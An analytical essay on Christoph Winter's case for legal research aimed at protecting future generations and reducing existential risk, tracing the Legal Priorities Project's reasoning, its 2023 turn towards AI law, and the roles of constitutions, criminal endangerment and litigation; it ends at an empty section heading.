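# Christoph Winter's case for legal research as a way to protect future generations and reduce existential risk

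## The argument and where it came from

Christoph Winter is a legal scholar who argues that academic lawyers should choose their research questions by how much good the answers could do. He and his colleagues concluded that the questions most worth studying concern people not yet born and catastrophes from which humanity could never recover. When they made this case publicly in 2020, Winter taught legal philosophy as an assistant professor at a Mexican university, the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), and held a visiting post in psychology at Harvard. According to ITAM, his doctoral work led him to defend a utilitarian theory of what the state should criminalise in fields such as artificial intelligence, gene editing and factory farming.

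The method comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then act on the answer. Many of them are also longtermists. The philosopher William MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that making the far future go better is "a key moral priority of our time" (quoted in *The History of AI Rights Research*, 2022). "Strong" longtermism is the view that it is the most important one. A leading concern of longtermists is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as an inescapable worldwide tyranny. Effective altruists compare problems by how much is at stake (importance), how little others are doing about them (neglectedness) and how much extra work would help (tractability).

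### From a student group to a research agenda

The idea came out of the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018. In August 2020 Jonas Schuett announced the launch of the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) on the Effective Altruism Forum. His post lists Winter as leader and Cullen O'Keefe, Eric Martínez and Schuett as the other founders. By then the group had held a seminar at Harvard Law School and organised a summer research fellowship. The LPP's 2022 annual report, by Alfredo Parra and Winter, dates the project's beginning to late 2019. The organisation is now called the Institute for Law and AI, according to the forum's entry under that name.

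*Legal Priorities Research*, the research agenda by Winter, Schuett and eight colleagues, followed in January 2021. In the first part, they argue that setting priorities in legal research is important and neglected, and describe their philosophical foundations and method.

LPP divided the work into two levels, in wording that the legal news site beSpacific reproduced. "Meta-level research" means finding out which problems legal researchers should work on, and "object-level research" means doing the legal work on those problems. For example, deciding that laboratory accidents deserve more attention than contract interpretation would be meta-level research, while analysing who should be liable for a laboratory accident would be object-level.

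Winter's longest account in his own words is a 2021 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project*. He describes legal priorities research as a subfield of global priorities research, in which philosophers and economists study which problems deserve resources first. "We still try to solve the biggest problems globally", he says, with law as the means, rather than the biggest problems within the law. Instead of looking for the worst fault in a legal system, which might be the cost of going to court, a scholar following Winter's approach would start from a global problem such as pandemics and ask what law could do about it.

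Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Legal scholars should choose their questions explicitly, and by the likely effect of the answers.
2. People not yet born matter morally, and there could be a very large number of them.
3. Present law protects them poorly. They have no vote, they have no standing (the right to bring a case before a court), and they get little weight in cost-benefit analysis.
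4. Few legal scholars work on this.
5. Law can change how things turn out for them.
6. So more legal research should go to protecting future generations, and especially to preventing existential catastrophe.

### Choosing questions by their effect

Winter asks scholars to set priorities and to be open about how they chose them and what they assumed, but he does not insist that they share his. He told Hear This Idea that the project's focus on future generations is one choice among several, that prioritising does not require longtermism, and that "you can prioritize differently". A scholar could accept his argument for setting priorities, apply it carefully, and decide to work on prisons.

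Some evidence suggests that lawyers seldom choose this way. John Bliss's *Existential Advocacy* (2024) cites a finding by the legal ethicist Deborah Rhode that only 14% of public interest law organisations go through extensive formal decision-making. That finding covers practising lawyers, not professors. The nearest evidence on scholarship concerns how articles are published. The Unjournal's *Legal Scholarship Candidates* (2026), an exploratory attempt to rank legal research by its likely impact, notes that student editors select law-review articles and that most legal scholarship gets no expert peer review. That leaves room for improvement, but it doesn't show that anyone can make the predictions Winter's method needs about which articles will do good.

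Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, is the best outside source on how LPP reasoned. He observed 59 of its virtual meetings over five months in 2021 and 2022, and interviewed 53 people in and around the field. He later joined its strategy discussions and generally agrees that existential risk matters, so his account is sympathetic.

### Future people, with and without longtermism

The longtermist case depends mainly on the number of future people. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) points out that recent defences of longtermism all appeal in some way to the astronomical scale of the far future. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, add that present people can predictably affect that future, most obviously by lowering existential risk.

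The appeal to scale is strong even when the reduction in risk is small. Bliss cites an estimate of perhaps 10¹⁶ future human lives of normal length. If a piece of legal work lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, then on that estimate it would save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives in expectation, or ten billion, more than the present population of the world. Even if each future life counted for a tenth of a present one, that would be equivalent to saving a billion present lives.

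The sum depends on treating a life that never begins as a loss. Some philosophers reject that. On "person-affecting" views, roughly, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who never exists cannot be worse off. The sum also requires a real risk that somebody can reduce. Estimates of that risk differ widely, even among supporters of the idea. Bliss reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, while MacAskill's figure is likely below one in a hundred. Since many longtermists name artificial intelligence as the largest source of risk, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that doubts about the arguments for AI risk also weaken the case for longtermism and make work on poverty or global health relatively more attractive.

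Bliss notes that LPP's agenda, written by ten people, grounds the protection of future generations primarily in utilitarianism but also in deontology (the ethics of duties and rights), virtue ethics and other traditions. Most of the people he interviewed were reluctant to embrace utilitarianism fully. LPP members rejected his suggestion that they were accountable to the "astronomical value" of the future, partly because the phrase seemed to imply strong longtermism, which most were uncertain or sceptical about.

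These other traditions give some support to protecting future generations, but they do not rank it the same way. Giacomo Floris (2026) argues on deontological grounds that distant future people already have a moral status as "expected persons", and therefore some rights today, but that these rights are less stringent than those of people now alive. Contractualism, on which an act is wrong if one cannot justify it to others, may favor a different priority altogether. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* applies it to the choice between causes and favors the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that protects people alive today.

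A reader who rejects longtermism can still accept a good deal of Winter's argument: the demand for explicit choice, the description of what the law does and fails to do for future people, the observation that there is little scholarship, and the claim that law could do better. A modest duty to later generations is then enough to justify some research. But the reader would have to give up the claim that this research should come before almost everything else, because that claim depends on there being very large numbers of future people and on giving their interests close to full weight.

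### How badly the law treats them

Future people cannot vote, and Winter infers from this that they have no lobby either. In a summary of Martínez and Winter's survey of law professors, Riley Harris explains how courts and cost-benefit analysis disadvantage them. In the United States, a plaintiff must have suffered harm or face immediate danger, which excludes harms to people of the next century. No court anywhere had yet allowed future generations to sue. Regulators also discount future benefits at a yearly rate. At 3% a year, a benefit worth one dollar in a hundred years counts for about five cents now, and the same benefit in two hundred years counts for about a quarter of a cent. Harris writes that most philosophers find this treatment of later people's interests unjustified.

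Legal protection of future generations has strengthened since 2020, mainly through climate cases. *Future generations litigation and transformative changes in environmental governance* describes a sharp rise over five years in lawsuits that invoke the interests of future generations, and in judgments that favour them. In the best-known case, the German Constitutional Court struck down a national climate law in 2021, citing a special duty of care for the benefit of future generations. Harris's remark that even strong constitutional protections go unenforced is therefore too sweeping. Winter names Germany and Brazil as places where constitutional protection has had real force.

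Courts elsewhere have been less willing. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), a federal appeals court dismissed the climate claims of 21 young people for lack of standing, even though they, unlike future generations, were already alive. The courts that have acted have also addressed climate change rather than the dangers that worry longtermists most. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in a thousand from climate change and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. The premise that the law protects future generations poorly holds up best for the risks most important to Winter's argument.

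### What neglect can and cannot prove

LPP made more than one claim about neglect, and not all are equally well supported. The agenda's abstract says that hardly anyone in law was asking which legal questions matter most. That is plausible, and nothing in the later literature contradicts it. According to Bliss, the ten authors also observed that legal scholars had paid little attention to existential risk.

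Two very prominent scholars had written about catastrophe in depth, which complicates this second claim. Richard Posner, a judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. Cass Sunstein published *Worst-Case Scenarios* in 2007 and *Averting Catastrophe* in 2021. Bliss describes them as the two most cited scholars in American legal academia. Sunstein examines why people feel little about unprecedented threats and overreact to vivid recent ones, and Posner examines how careless prophecies of doom lead others to dismiss real dangers. Both points reappear in the literature on existential risk.

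Yet Bliss also notes that neither author connected his work to that literature, and three books by two authors over seventeen years are too few to make a field. A narrower version of the neglect claim still holds. Legal scholars had studied catastrophe, but few had studied the permanent loss of humanity's future as a separate legal problem.

LPP had more predecessors on the general subject of duties to later generations. Ben Chester Cheong, in *Bending the arc of law*, cites Edith Brown Weiss's 1989 book on international law, *In Fairness to Future Generations*. *For you will still be here tomorrow* describes intergenerational equity, the principle that one generation owes fair treatment to the next, as "largely forgotten" until recent lawsuits and bills revived it. How neglected the subject looks depends on how narrowly it is defined. A reader of *Legal priorities research* quoted on the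 forum the agenda's statement that "very few people are working on animal law from a longtermist perspective". That is no doubt true, but it is also true of most pairings of two small fields.

Suppose the neglect is real. It matters because of diminishing returns: the first few people to work on a problem tend to find the easiest gains. Effective altruists often write the three tests as a product:

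good done per extra scholar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage growth in effort) × (percentage growth in effort ÷ extra scholar)

Only the last factor measures neglect. Adding one scholar to a field of ten increases the effort by 10%, while adding one to a field of a thousand increases it by 0.1%, so the small field has a hundredfold advantage on this factor. But if extra effort solves nothing, the middle factor is zero and so is the product. Scholars may also have neglected a question for a good reason, such as that law cannot affect it. LPP seems to have understood this. Its members rated AI important and neglected, but at first held back from it because they saw less that law could do there.

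Neglect of this research is also temporary, and each scholar who takes it up slightly reduces the need for more. By December 2021, LPP and the University of Hamburg were inviting papers on how law could sustain life hundreds or even thousands of years ahead, and their call listed the agenda as suggested reading (The Faculty Lounge, *Call for Proposals*, 2021).

### Whether law can change the outcome

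The claim that law can predictably affect the long-term future is the weakest part of the argument, and the one on which Winter is most tentative. In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Martínez and Winter defend it chiefly by reporting that most law professors they surveyed believe it. A reader commented on the article that lawmakers cannot foresee the effects of their rules on something as complex as the climate, and that without firm criteria for a violation, they can only write mission statements that no court can apply. The reader added that values change, so a law written to protect the future may enforce preferences that future people do not share.

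The people Bliss interviewed answered the worry about values by saying they would protect only what almost anyone would want, such as survival and a basic level of well-being, and would keep later generations' options open. Preventing extinction does both. It also partly eases the worry about foresight. Because extinction is permanent, a law that averts it has a lasting effect even if the law itself doesn't last. This matters because, as Winter notes, the average constitution lasts only about 16 years. Neither answer makes it easier to write a rule that prevents the catastrophe.

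Winter himself raised a further doubt when he discussed the rise of human rights on Hear This Idea. He said it is "really not clear" whether to start with legal procedures or with an earlier cause, the universalist way of thinking that let people adopt such rights. If the change in thinking came first, a lawyer who wanted to help future generations might do better to work on public morality than on legal doctrine.

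The argument also requires that legal research can change the law, a step that the usual summaries skip. The Unjournal's *Legal scholarship* argues in general that it can, through the drafting of statutes and the reasoning of courts, and the 2026 prototype describes judicial use of scholarship as substantial and rising. This gives some support to legal research as a whole. It is harder to tell how often an article on a risk that has never materialised influences a legislature or a judge, and there is little evidence on this.

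### The objection from present injustice

Bliss reports a widespread backlash against the movement, citing articles by the philosopher Kieran Setiya and the writer Émile Torres. Critics commonly charge, in his summary, that work on existential risk distracts, perhaps by design, from existing suffering and injustice, and serves the techno-utopian fantasies of billionaire donors. *Philosophy against the present* also criticizes longtermists' stance on systemic problems and climate change, and points to the technology money behind their institutes. Lawmakers raise a similar objection, according to one of Bliss's interviewees, asking how they can think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat".

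Bliss considers the public criticism shallow and badly informed about the people he studied. Some of them came from social justice movements and see their current work as a continuation of that effort. Their main reply to the criticism is that an existential catastrophe would kill or ruin people alive today. Measures against the worst disasters also overlap with measures against smaller, likelier ones. Stricter laboratory safety, for instance, would guard against both ordinary and extreme outbreaks.

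The reply is good and does not depend on longtermism, but it changes the calculation because it counts only the eight billion or so people now living. On that count, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a hundred thousand saves 80,000 lives in expectation. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that some health programmes in Guinea save a life for about $4,500, so saving 80,000 lives at that price would cost $360 million. Legal work on existential risk would be a better use of money if it achieved the same reduction for less. It might, if the risk is anywhere near Ord's estimate and law can do much to reduce it. If the risk is closer to MacAskill's estimate, or law can do little about it, the health programmes save more lives for the money. The comparison also doesn't answer the critics' valid point that a person who suffers injustice now has a claim against those responsible,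 and that this claim does not shrink because some other project would save more lives.

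## Which problems came first, and why the order changed

A lawyer who agrees that existential risk deserves more attention still has to decide which risk to work on. LPP first set out its priorities in August 2020, changed them five months later, and announced a shift towards artificial intelligence in 2023.

### The lists of 2020 and 2021

At its launch, LPP named four areas: the governance of advanced AI, risks from synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms, which could produce pathogens worse than natural ones), extreme risks from climate change, and the design and decision-making of institutions. In the research agenda of January 2021, Winter and colleagues kept three of these and replaced climate change with "meta-research", the study of how to choose and carry out legal research. They put space governance and animal law on a second list for later work. Climate change returned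 in 2022, when Daniel Bertram wrote a new chapter on it for the agenda.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious omission. When a reader asked about them at LPP's launch, LPP replied that it was considering nuclear security but had to be selective, and that the subject might be less neglected than the others. This is a fair use of the three tests. Nuclear security did not make the agenda's second list either. Nuclear war does appear in the AI chapter, which the National Academies' *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023) reprinted as background reading for a webinar. The chapter warns that an AI system able to find a country's hidden retaliatory weapons would upset the balance in which neither side attacks because the other could strike back.

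The estimates Bliss cites from Toby Ord are consistent with LPP's answer. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in ten from AI but only one in a thousand from nuclear war, the same as his figure for climate change. However, he counts only outcomes from which humanity never recovers, so a nuclear war that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be excluded. A lawyer who cared mainly about people now alive would probably rank nuclear weapons much higher than LPP did.

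### Why pandemics came before AI

AI ranked first on both lists, but early in his study Bliss found LPP concentrating on engineered pandemics. Its members thought that a pandemic could kill large numbers of people and harm later generations, that governments were paying the problem little attention, and that lawsuits might help address unsafe laboratories. They hesitated over AI only because it seemed harder to make progress on.

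The agenda's AI chapter shows why. It said there was "no simple answer" to how legal scholarship could best help, and that little, if any, known work tried to predict how law would shape the development of AI. It also left open whether governments should wait before regulating, in case early rules provoked a backlash. By contrast, a lawyer worried about pandemics could at least identify a laboratory and its safety practices, and possibly a defendant.

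Ranking the problems by tractability alone would have produced yet another order, with climate change first. On Hear This Idea in October 2021, Winter discussed why the law professors in his survey with Martínez rated climate change so highly as an area where law could help the long-term future. He suggested that people know much more about limiting the effects of climate change than about solving AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what humans want. AI did best on importance, and pandemics did fairly well on everything.

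Somebody then has to weigh the tests against each other. The usual formula multiplies them, but Bliss reports verbal judgments, such as "less tractable", which can't be multiplied. LPP's members settled their priorities in long discussions, some at retreats on the organisation's "theory of change", its account of how its work would lead to the results it wanted. Bliss attended one that lasted three days. This is a reasonable way for a small group to decide, and it makes changing course easy. But the ranking is hard for an outsider to check, because two careful people could apply the same tests and disagree.

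### The revision of 2023

The Legal Priorities Project announced the change of course in its annual report for 2022, published on 2 May 2023. Parra and Winter gave five reasons for the change.

Three of the reasons concern AI. Researchers now expected transformative AI much sooner, a change that Parra and Winter admit they had not foreseen two and a half years earlier. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also made legal scholars and policymakers take AI seriously. And specialists had begun to agree on measures that might reduce the risk, such as safety evaluations of AI models and controls on the computing hardware needed to train them. The last two reasons address the earlier worry about tractability. In 2021, a lawyer who wanted to reduce AI risk had few willing listeners and no agreed proposal to offer them. By 2023 there were more of both. Bliss likewise attributes LPP's shift to new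 openings for legal and political action.

Parra and Winter saw risks as well as benefits in the new interest. They feared that officials might recognise how powerful AI was without taking alignment seriously, and then lock in hazardous policies. They therefore put a higher value on legal work that prevents bad rules.

Wider interest also makes a field less neglected, which by LPP's own tests should count against it. The best reply is that general excitement about AI is different from careful legal work on its worst risks. LawAI, the present organisation, describes itself in *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, which cites "a clear gap in rigorous legal research" on AI as a reason for specialising. That gap is probably closing. LawAI received 6,089 applications for its research fellowships in 2025, up from 638 the year before, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Most applicants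 will not become researchers in the field, but the case for prioritising AI must now rest more on importance and tractability than it did in 2021.

The other two reasons concern longtermism and future generations. One was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the main funder of the FTX Foundation, which included the Future Fund. According to the forum's entry *Institute for Law and AI*, LPP had received nearly $1.2 million from the Future Fund by July 2022, slightly more than LPP spent in all of 2022. On 11 November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's team announced that they had resigned, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI 2023). A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy.

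Parra and Winter mention that some large effective altruist funders had cut back and that LPP wanted more varied sources of money. But they say the research changed for reputational reasons, because legal academics and policymakers had become less receptive to openly longtermist work after FTX collapsed in late 2022. This gave scholars no reason to doubt the longtermist argument itself, since a donor's fraud is no evidence about how much future people matter.

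The final reason they gave was that LPP had succeeded in making the case that protecting future generations is common sense, so further work on it would bring diminishing returns, both in new insights and in reputation. That may well be true of more surveys and papers from the same small team, but it doesn't mean that the law had begun to protect future people well. The claim of success also seems to conflict with the complaint that audiences were growing wary, though both can be true if people like the idea of protecting their descendants but distrust the movement that promotes it.

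The main changes were these:

| Direction | Work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More | Existential risk, and AI risk above the others | Shorter timelines and new interest from policymakers |
| More | Specific AI measures that decision-makers could soon use | Growing agreement on what would help |
| More | US law, including free speech, platform liability and the powers of agencies | With short timelines, an American company was likelier to build transformative AI |
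| More | Reports and primers for decision-makers | Academic publishing is slower |
| Less | General legal protection of future generations | Diminishing returns |
| Less | Surveys of law professors and other research meant to build the field | This work assumed longer timelines |

Winter was cutting back some of his own work, since he and Martínez had run the surveys. The shift was gradual, though. Laurens Prins was still preparing an internal report on legal strategies against biological risk, based on interviews and a survey of specialists, and LPP continued to study what international law requires states to do about existential risk.

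### The Most Important Case Hypothesis

After choosing AI as the problem, researchers still have to work out which AI laws are worth having. Cost-benefit analysis does this by adding up all the effects of a law, each weighted by its probability. Parra and Winter proposed a simplification, the Most Important Case Hypothesis, which holds that a few terms may dominate the sum. They tentatively define it as the idea that most of a law's net effect on society may depend on how well it handles "a small number of extremely important cases", rather than on how well it works on average. A "case" here is any situation in which the law makes a very large difference, whether or not it reaches a court.

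An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Law A simplifies a routine procedure. It brings $2 billion in benefits and leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. Law B costs $1 billion and is useless in ordinary times, but it lowers the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. Its expected value is:

0.0001 × $100 trillion − $1 billion = $10 billion − $1 billion = $9 billion

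Law B is much the better law, although nearly everyone who ever deals with it will see only the cost. Now suppose that it lowers the risk by a hundredth as much, or one in a million:

0.000001 × $100 trillion − $1 billion = $0.1 billion − $1 billion = −$0.9 billion

Law B now loses money, and law A is the better choice. The two laws tie when the reduction is 0.003 percentage points, so an error of a little over threefold can change which law comes out ahead. Bliss notes that estimates of existential risk could be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction. The effect of a single law is a small change in that number, so it should be even harder to estimate. It may not even be clear whether the law lowers or raises the risk. If law B drove AI developers to a country with weaker rules and so raised the risk by 0.01 percentage points, it would lose $11 billion.

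Experience will not settle the matter either. If no catastrophe happens, that is the likeliest result with or without law B.

The timing of the catastrophe also matters if the analyst discounts future losses. Parra and Winter have in mind a longtermist analysis without the usual discount rates. At 3% a year, a $100 trillion loss a century from now counts as about $5.2 trillion today. Law B's benefit then falls to about $0.5 billion, which is less than its cost. If the same loss is ten years away, the benefit is about $7.4 billion and law B is still much better than law A. Shorter AI timelines can therefore partly replace longtermism in the original argument, because a danger that is close enough can justify expensive precautions even under ordinary government accounting. Parra and Winter cite Thornley and Shulman, who argued in 2023 that advocates should use and appeal to traditional analysis.

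LPP planned to have forecasters estimate how particular laws would change the probability of particular disasters. Parra and Winter warned that some of the methods might not work, and that the hypothesis itself "may fail entirely for other reasons". One difficulty is that forecasters usually improve by learning how their predictions turned out, but these disasters would either never happen or leave nobody to check the predictions.

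The part of the estimate that depends on judges is easier to study. Many laws work only if judges apply them as the drafters intended, and Martínez, Winter and Piotr Bystranowski were working on experiments in which groups of real judges decide the same catastrophe cases under different laws. The results could show which laws lead judges to step in, but not how often their intervention would prevent the catastrophe.

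The hypothesis is useful mainly as a warning against judging a law only by its everyday performance. Using it to rank laws would require a number that nobody can yet supply. LPP did not rely on it much, as Parra and Winter expected to spend most of their research time on more traditional legal analysis of measures that they or others already considered promising.

### What remains of the original case

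LPP, now the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), works only on AI. Winter directs it and is an assistant professor at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to CSaP's *Dr Christoph Winter*. In 2025 he co-wrote articles on compute thresholds, the amounts of computing power above which special rules apply to an AI model, and on law-following AI, the proposal that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal actions. He also advised the European AI Office on the safety and security chapter of its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. His work still starts from a global problem and asks what law can do about it, and he is still concerned about catastrophe, but future generations have become much less prominent. In 2022 LPP's stated aims were to mitigate existential risk and promote the flourishing of future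 generations, whereas LawAI's stated aim is now "security, welfare, and the rule of law" as AI develops. When Winter recommended law-following AI to the European Parliament in July 2025, he argued from democracy, saying that laws express the collective will and citizens can change them. The new wording may reflect the audience more than a change of belief, given what he and Parra had written about wariness of longtermism. The 2021 agenda included the question of what people could do today to make AI easier to govern later, and this idea survives in LawAI's theme for 2026, "radical optionality", which is about keeping governments able to change course as AI develops. Winter's case for urgency now rests on a much shorter horizon than the one he began with, as he argues that the legal decisions of the next few years will plausibly shape humanity's path "for decades to come".

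## What law and lawyers were supposed to do

When his work still centred on future generations, Winter divided the laws that might help them into two groups. Some laws protect future people in general, for example by giving them constitutional rights. Others guard against a particular danger, such as an engineered pandemic, which helps ensure that there are future people at all. He told Hear This Idea that precise rules might be better in the near term, but that later judges could read more into a broad clause than its drafters intended if people came to care about a wider range of others. Judging from history, he thought they might.

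### Constitutional rights across time

General protection of future generations is already common in constitutional texts. In *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, Araújo and Koessler (2021) searched all national constitutions, past and present, and found that 81 of the 196 in force mentioned future generations. The growth began in the early 1990s. In a 2022 Verfassungsblog article of the same title, they explain that older references were mostly in preambles, while newer ones more often impose a duty on the state. Many come from Africa and the former communist countries, which were writing new constitutions at the time. According to JESC (2025), 15 of the 27 EU member states have a constitutional commitment to protecting future generations.

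Most of these clauses concern the environment or natural resources. Martínez and Winter noted on Verfassungsblog that a reference to future generations stands on its own in only 22% of the constitutions. A duty to preserve forests, for example, is of little use to a lawyer trying to reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic.

Many of the clauses have also had little effect. Winter gave the example of two funds for future generations that the constitutions of Nigeria and South Sudan provided for but neither country created. Even the four countries that Araújo and Koessler chose for their strong protection have a mixed record. Hungary has an ombudsman for future generations, but the office is weaker than the one it replaced. Norway's Supreme Court held that the constitution's environmental article has some legal force, but set a very high threshold for enforcing it.

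Winter concluded that special institutions had achieved less than clauses that grew out of environmental rights. His "best guess", with an emphasis on "guess", was that lawyers should tie the rights of far-future people to those of people alive now by arguing that fundamental rights apply regardless of time. A right to life would then protect someone born in 2200 for the same reason it protects a baby today.

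The German climate ruling of 2021 was one of Winter's best examples, but it supports the narrower idea of protecting the future freedom of people already alive. Young activists brought the case, as Koessler and Araújo (2021) recount in *A Novel German Precedent for Protecting Future Generations*. The court objected that the climate act lacked detail on emission cuts from 2031 onwards, which it said created a disproportionate risk to people's freedom later on. Most of the plaintiffs could expect to be alive in the 2030s. IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Future Rights of Present Generations* contrasts this approach with that of courts, mostly in the global south, that treat future generations themselves as holders of rights. In 2018, for instance, Colombia's Supreme Court upheld a claim by plaintiffs aged 7 to 25 against deforestation in the Amazon.

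A rule that protects the later lives of today's children reaches perhaps ninety years ahead. Extending it to somebody born in 2300 takes another legal step, which some lawyers think is a mistake. *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations’ “Rights”* argues that states' existing constitutional duties can safeguard the future without giving rights to people who do not exist. Verfassungsblog (2025) adds that enthusiasts read too much into constitutional clauses and non-binding texts such as the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations. The International Court of Justice was also cautious in its advisory opinion on climate change, giving the principle of fairness between generations no separate legal effect, according to Verfassungsblog (2026).

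But the narrower rule may be enough for existential risk. A catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people alive now, so a living plaintiff's right to life already covers it.

### The arsonist and the AI developer

Winter looked to criminal law to address particular dangers. Endangerment offences make it a crime to create a danger, whether or not harm follows. They suit existential risk because no court would be left to punish anyone after an extinction, so the law can only act while the danger exists and before the harm occurs.

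On Hear This Idea, Winter built up his example in three steps:

1. Somebody sets fire to a house without knowing that a person is inside. The person escapes unhurt. The arsonist still gets extra punishment, because the fire put an actual life at risk.
2. Somebody sets the same fire, but the house is empty. Nobody was in danger, yet the law may still punish the arsonist for taking the risk that somebody was inside.
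3. A developer builds transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, without making sure that it will not go "horribly wrong". Winter said that this "might already fit this criterion", even if the developer does not understand the risk or know who bears it.

The argument depends on the example of the empty house, because there the law punishes someone for taking a risk. The size of that risk is the chance that somebody is inside multiplied by the chance that the fire kills them. If those were, hypothetically, one in five and one in ten, the risk of a death would be one in fifty. Legislators can estimate both numbers from past fires. With AI, they would need the chance that a system is dangerous and the chance that the danger ends in catastrophe, and they have no record of past catastrophes to use. A prosecutor would have to prove the danger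 beyond reasonable doubt while experts disagreed about whether it existed. Legislators could remove that burden by declaring the activity dangerous in itself, as the law does with drunk driving, which is a crime even on an empty road. They would then have to decide whether the activity is dangerous despite the same disagreement among experts.

Causation is also harder to show. In an endangerment case, the prosecutor does not have to prove that the defendant caused harm, but must still prove that the defendant created the danger. That is easier when one person lights a fire than when one company trains an AI system and others modify and deploy it. The developer might also argue that a rival would have built the same thing six months later. That is a poor defence in court, but if it is true, the prosecution may not have made the world safer.

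The analogy is weakest on intent, because a developer means to build a useful product, which is legal, while an arsonist means to burn down a house, which is usually a crime in any case. The prosecutor would therefore have to show that the developer was reckless or negligent, and the court would need a standard of adequate care to judge that. Without one, Winter's phrase "without making sure" could cover nearly every developer, since none can be certain, or hardly any, since most take some precautions.

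The example works better as a model for a new statute than as a reading of existing law. A statute could list the precautions, such as particular tests before release, and punish a developer for skipping them. The difficulty would then be choosing tests that reduce the danger.

### From reading the law to changing it

Winter advised starting with existing law. He complained that people often debate how to regulate a new technology without checking which rules already apply to it. A country with no statute on self-driving cars still has laws on the safe development of products, and he thought the same must be true of other technologies everywhere.

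Cullen O'Keefe's work on antitrust is a good example of this kind of research. If AI developers agreed not to build unsafe systems, they could violate competition law, which usually forbids rivals from agreeing not to make a product. O'Keefe argued that courts might treat the restriction more leniently if it came from a professional body's ethical standards, although he did not claim that they would clearly uphold it. Lawyers can help here without new legislation by telling developers how they may cooperate.

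Where existing law is inadequate, somebody has to draft a better rule. Jonas Schuett advised legislators against using the term "artificial intelligence" to define the scope of AI regulation, because no existing definition was good enough for that purpose. He suggested that they name the techniques, uses and capabilities that create the risks they want to reduce.

Lawyers can also advise policymakers. In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project analysed a British bill on the well-being of future generations and the planned UN Declaration on Future Generations, among other policy efforts. Bliss watched its members debate at length whether to send comments on the UN declaration. They asked what would happen if they did nothing, and what else they could do with the same hours. They also planned backwards from the final goal of safeguarding humanity's long-term potential, which they described in one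 document as "far too vague to guide our decision-making". The nearer steps were more practical, such as getting to know organisations that already worked with policymakers.

### The case for going to court

Winter was unsure how much lawyers should rely on litigation, but he saw a case for it. Legislators answer to voters, who do not include future people. In a liberal democracy, courts are supposed to protect groups that lose out in elections, and future people are such a group, even though they may greatly outnumber the living. He also observed that everyone else working on the long-term future was already concentrating on legislators and neglecting the courts.

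The comparison with political minorities is limited because members of a minority can bring their own case, describe how the state has treated them and tell their lawyers what they want, while future people cannot. Harris writes that no court has admitted future people as plaintiffs, but the Environmental Law Institute counts a handful of cases in which one has, including *Minors Oposa*, a Philippine case from the 1990s, and a Pakistani case from 2016. The disagreement is probably about how to describe cases in which a court lets living children sue on behalf of later generations as well as themselves.

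Christoph Bublitz and Winter proposed a rule on Verfassungsblog that would not need future people as plaintiffs. Under their rule, *in dubio pro futura* ("when in doubt, for the future"), a judge with several legally acceptable outcomes to choose from should pick the one that is best for the future. They argue that the losing party has no legal complaint, because the law entitles the parties only to an acceptable decision. That may be right, but the judge still has to work out which outcome is best for the future, which nobody could do in most ordinary disputes.

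Some of the lawyers Bliss interviewed hoped that judges, who are used to reasoning from abstract values, would accept that human rights hold across time. Others worried that judges look back to precedent and have little training in probability, a serious handicap when the whole case concerns a small chance of an enormous loss. Scholars of social movements also warn that a victory in court can change little in practice. LPP noted in internal papers that a case may be worth bringing for its side effects, since even a defeat can educate the public or attract supporters. This is true, but it makes litigation very hard to evaluate, because almost any result can count as a success.

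Winter was also unsure how much litigation could contribute that technical work on AI safety could not. A court can order a laboratory to stop or pay damages, but it cannot order anyone to discover how to align an AI system. Litigation should therefore help most when a precaution exists and a developer refuses to pay for it.

### Clients who cannot answer

A lawyer who acts for future generations has clients who can never instruct, correct or dismiss her. Some of the lawyers Bliss interviewed refused to say that they "represented" future people, because a lawyer's duty to a client seems to require that the client can communicate. One suggested that lawyers in this position had to hold themselves accountable, through the integrity of their moral reasoning and their commitment to having an impact. This is a weak safeguard, because a lawyer could meet that standard and still be sincerely mistaken.

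The law lets guardians act for some clients who cannot speak for themselves, such as infants. A court can look into how the child is doing and replace a bad guardian, but nobody can check how people in 2300 are doing.

A better answer is for the lawyers to claim less and keep to the basic needs and open options that Bliss's interviewees said they would protect. A contributor to Verfassungsblog sets a similar limit for judges, arguing that courts may legitimately rule on future affairs when this preserves choice.

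That answer works for extinction, but less well when safety and freedom conflict. Permanent government surveillance of every biological laboratory in the world, for example, might prevent an engineered pandemic but might also make a lasting tyranny easier to impose, and no lawyer can ask future people which danger they would rather face. The answer also leaves open how much living people should have to give up for the protection.

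Test cases could also harm living plaintiffs, who may want a quick settlement while their lawyers want a precedent. Bliss reports that LPP was aware of this and wanted to avoid repeating the mistreatment of plaintiffs in some civil rights cases.

### What 516 law professors believed

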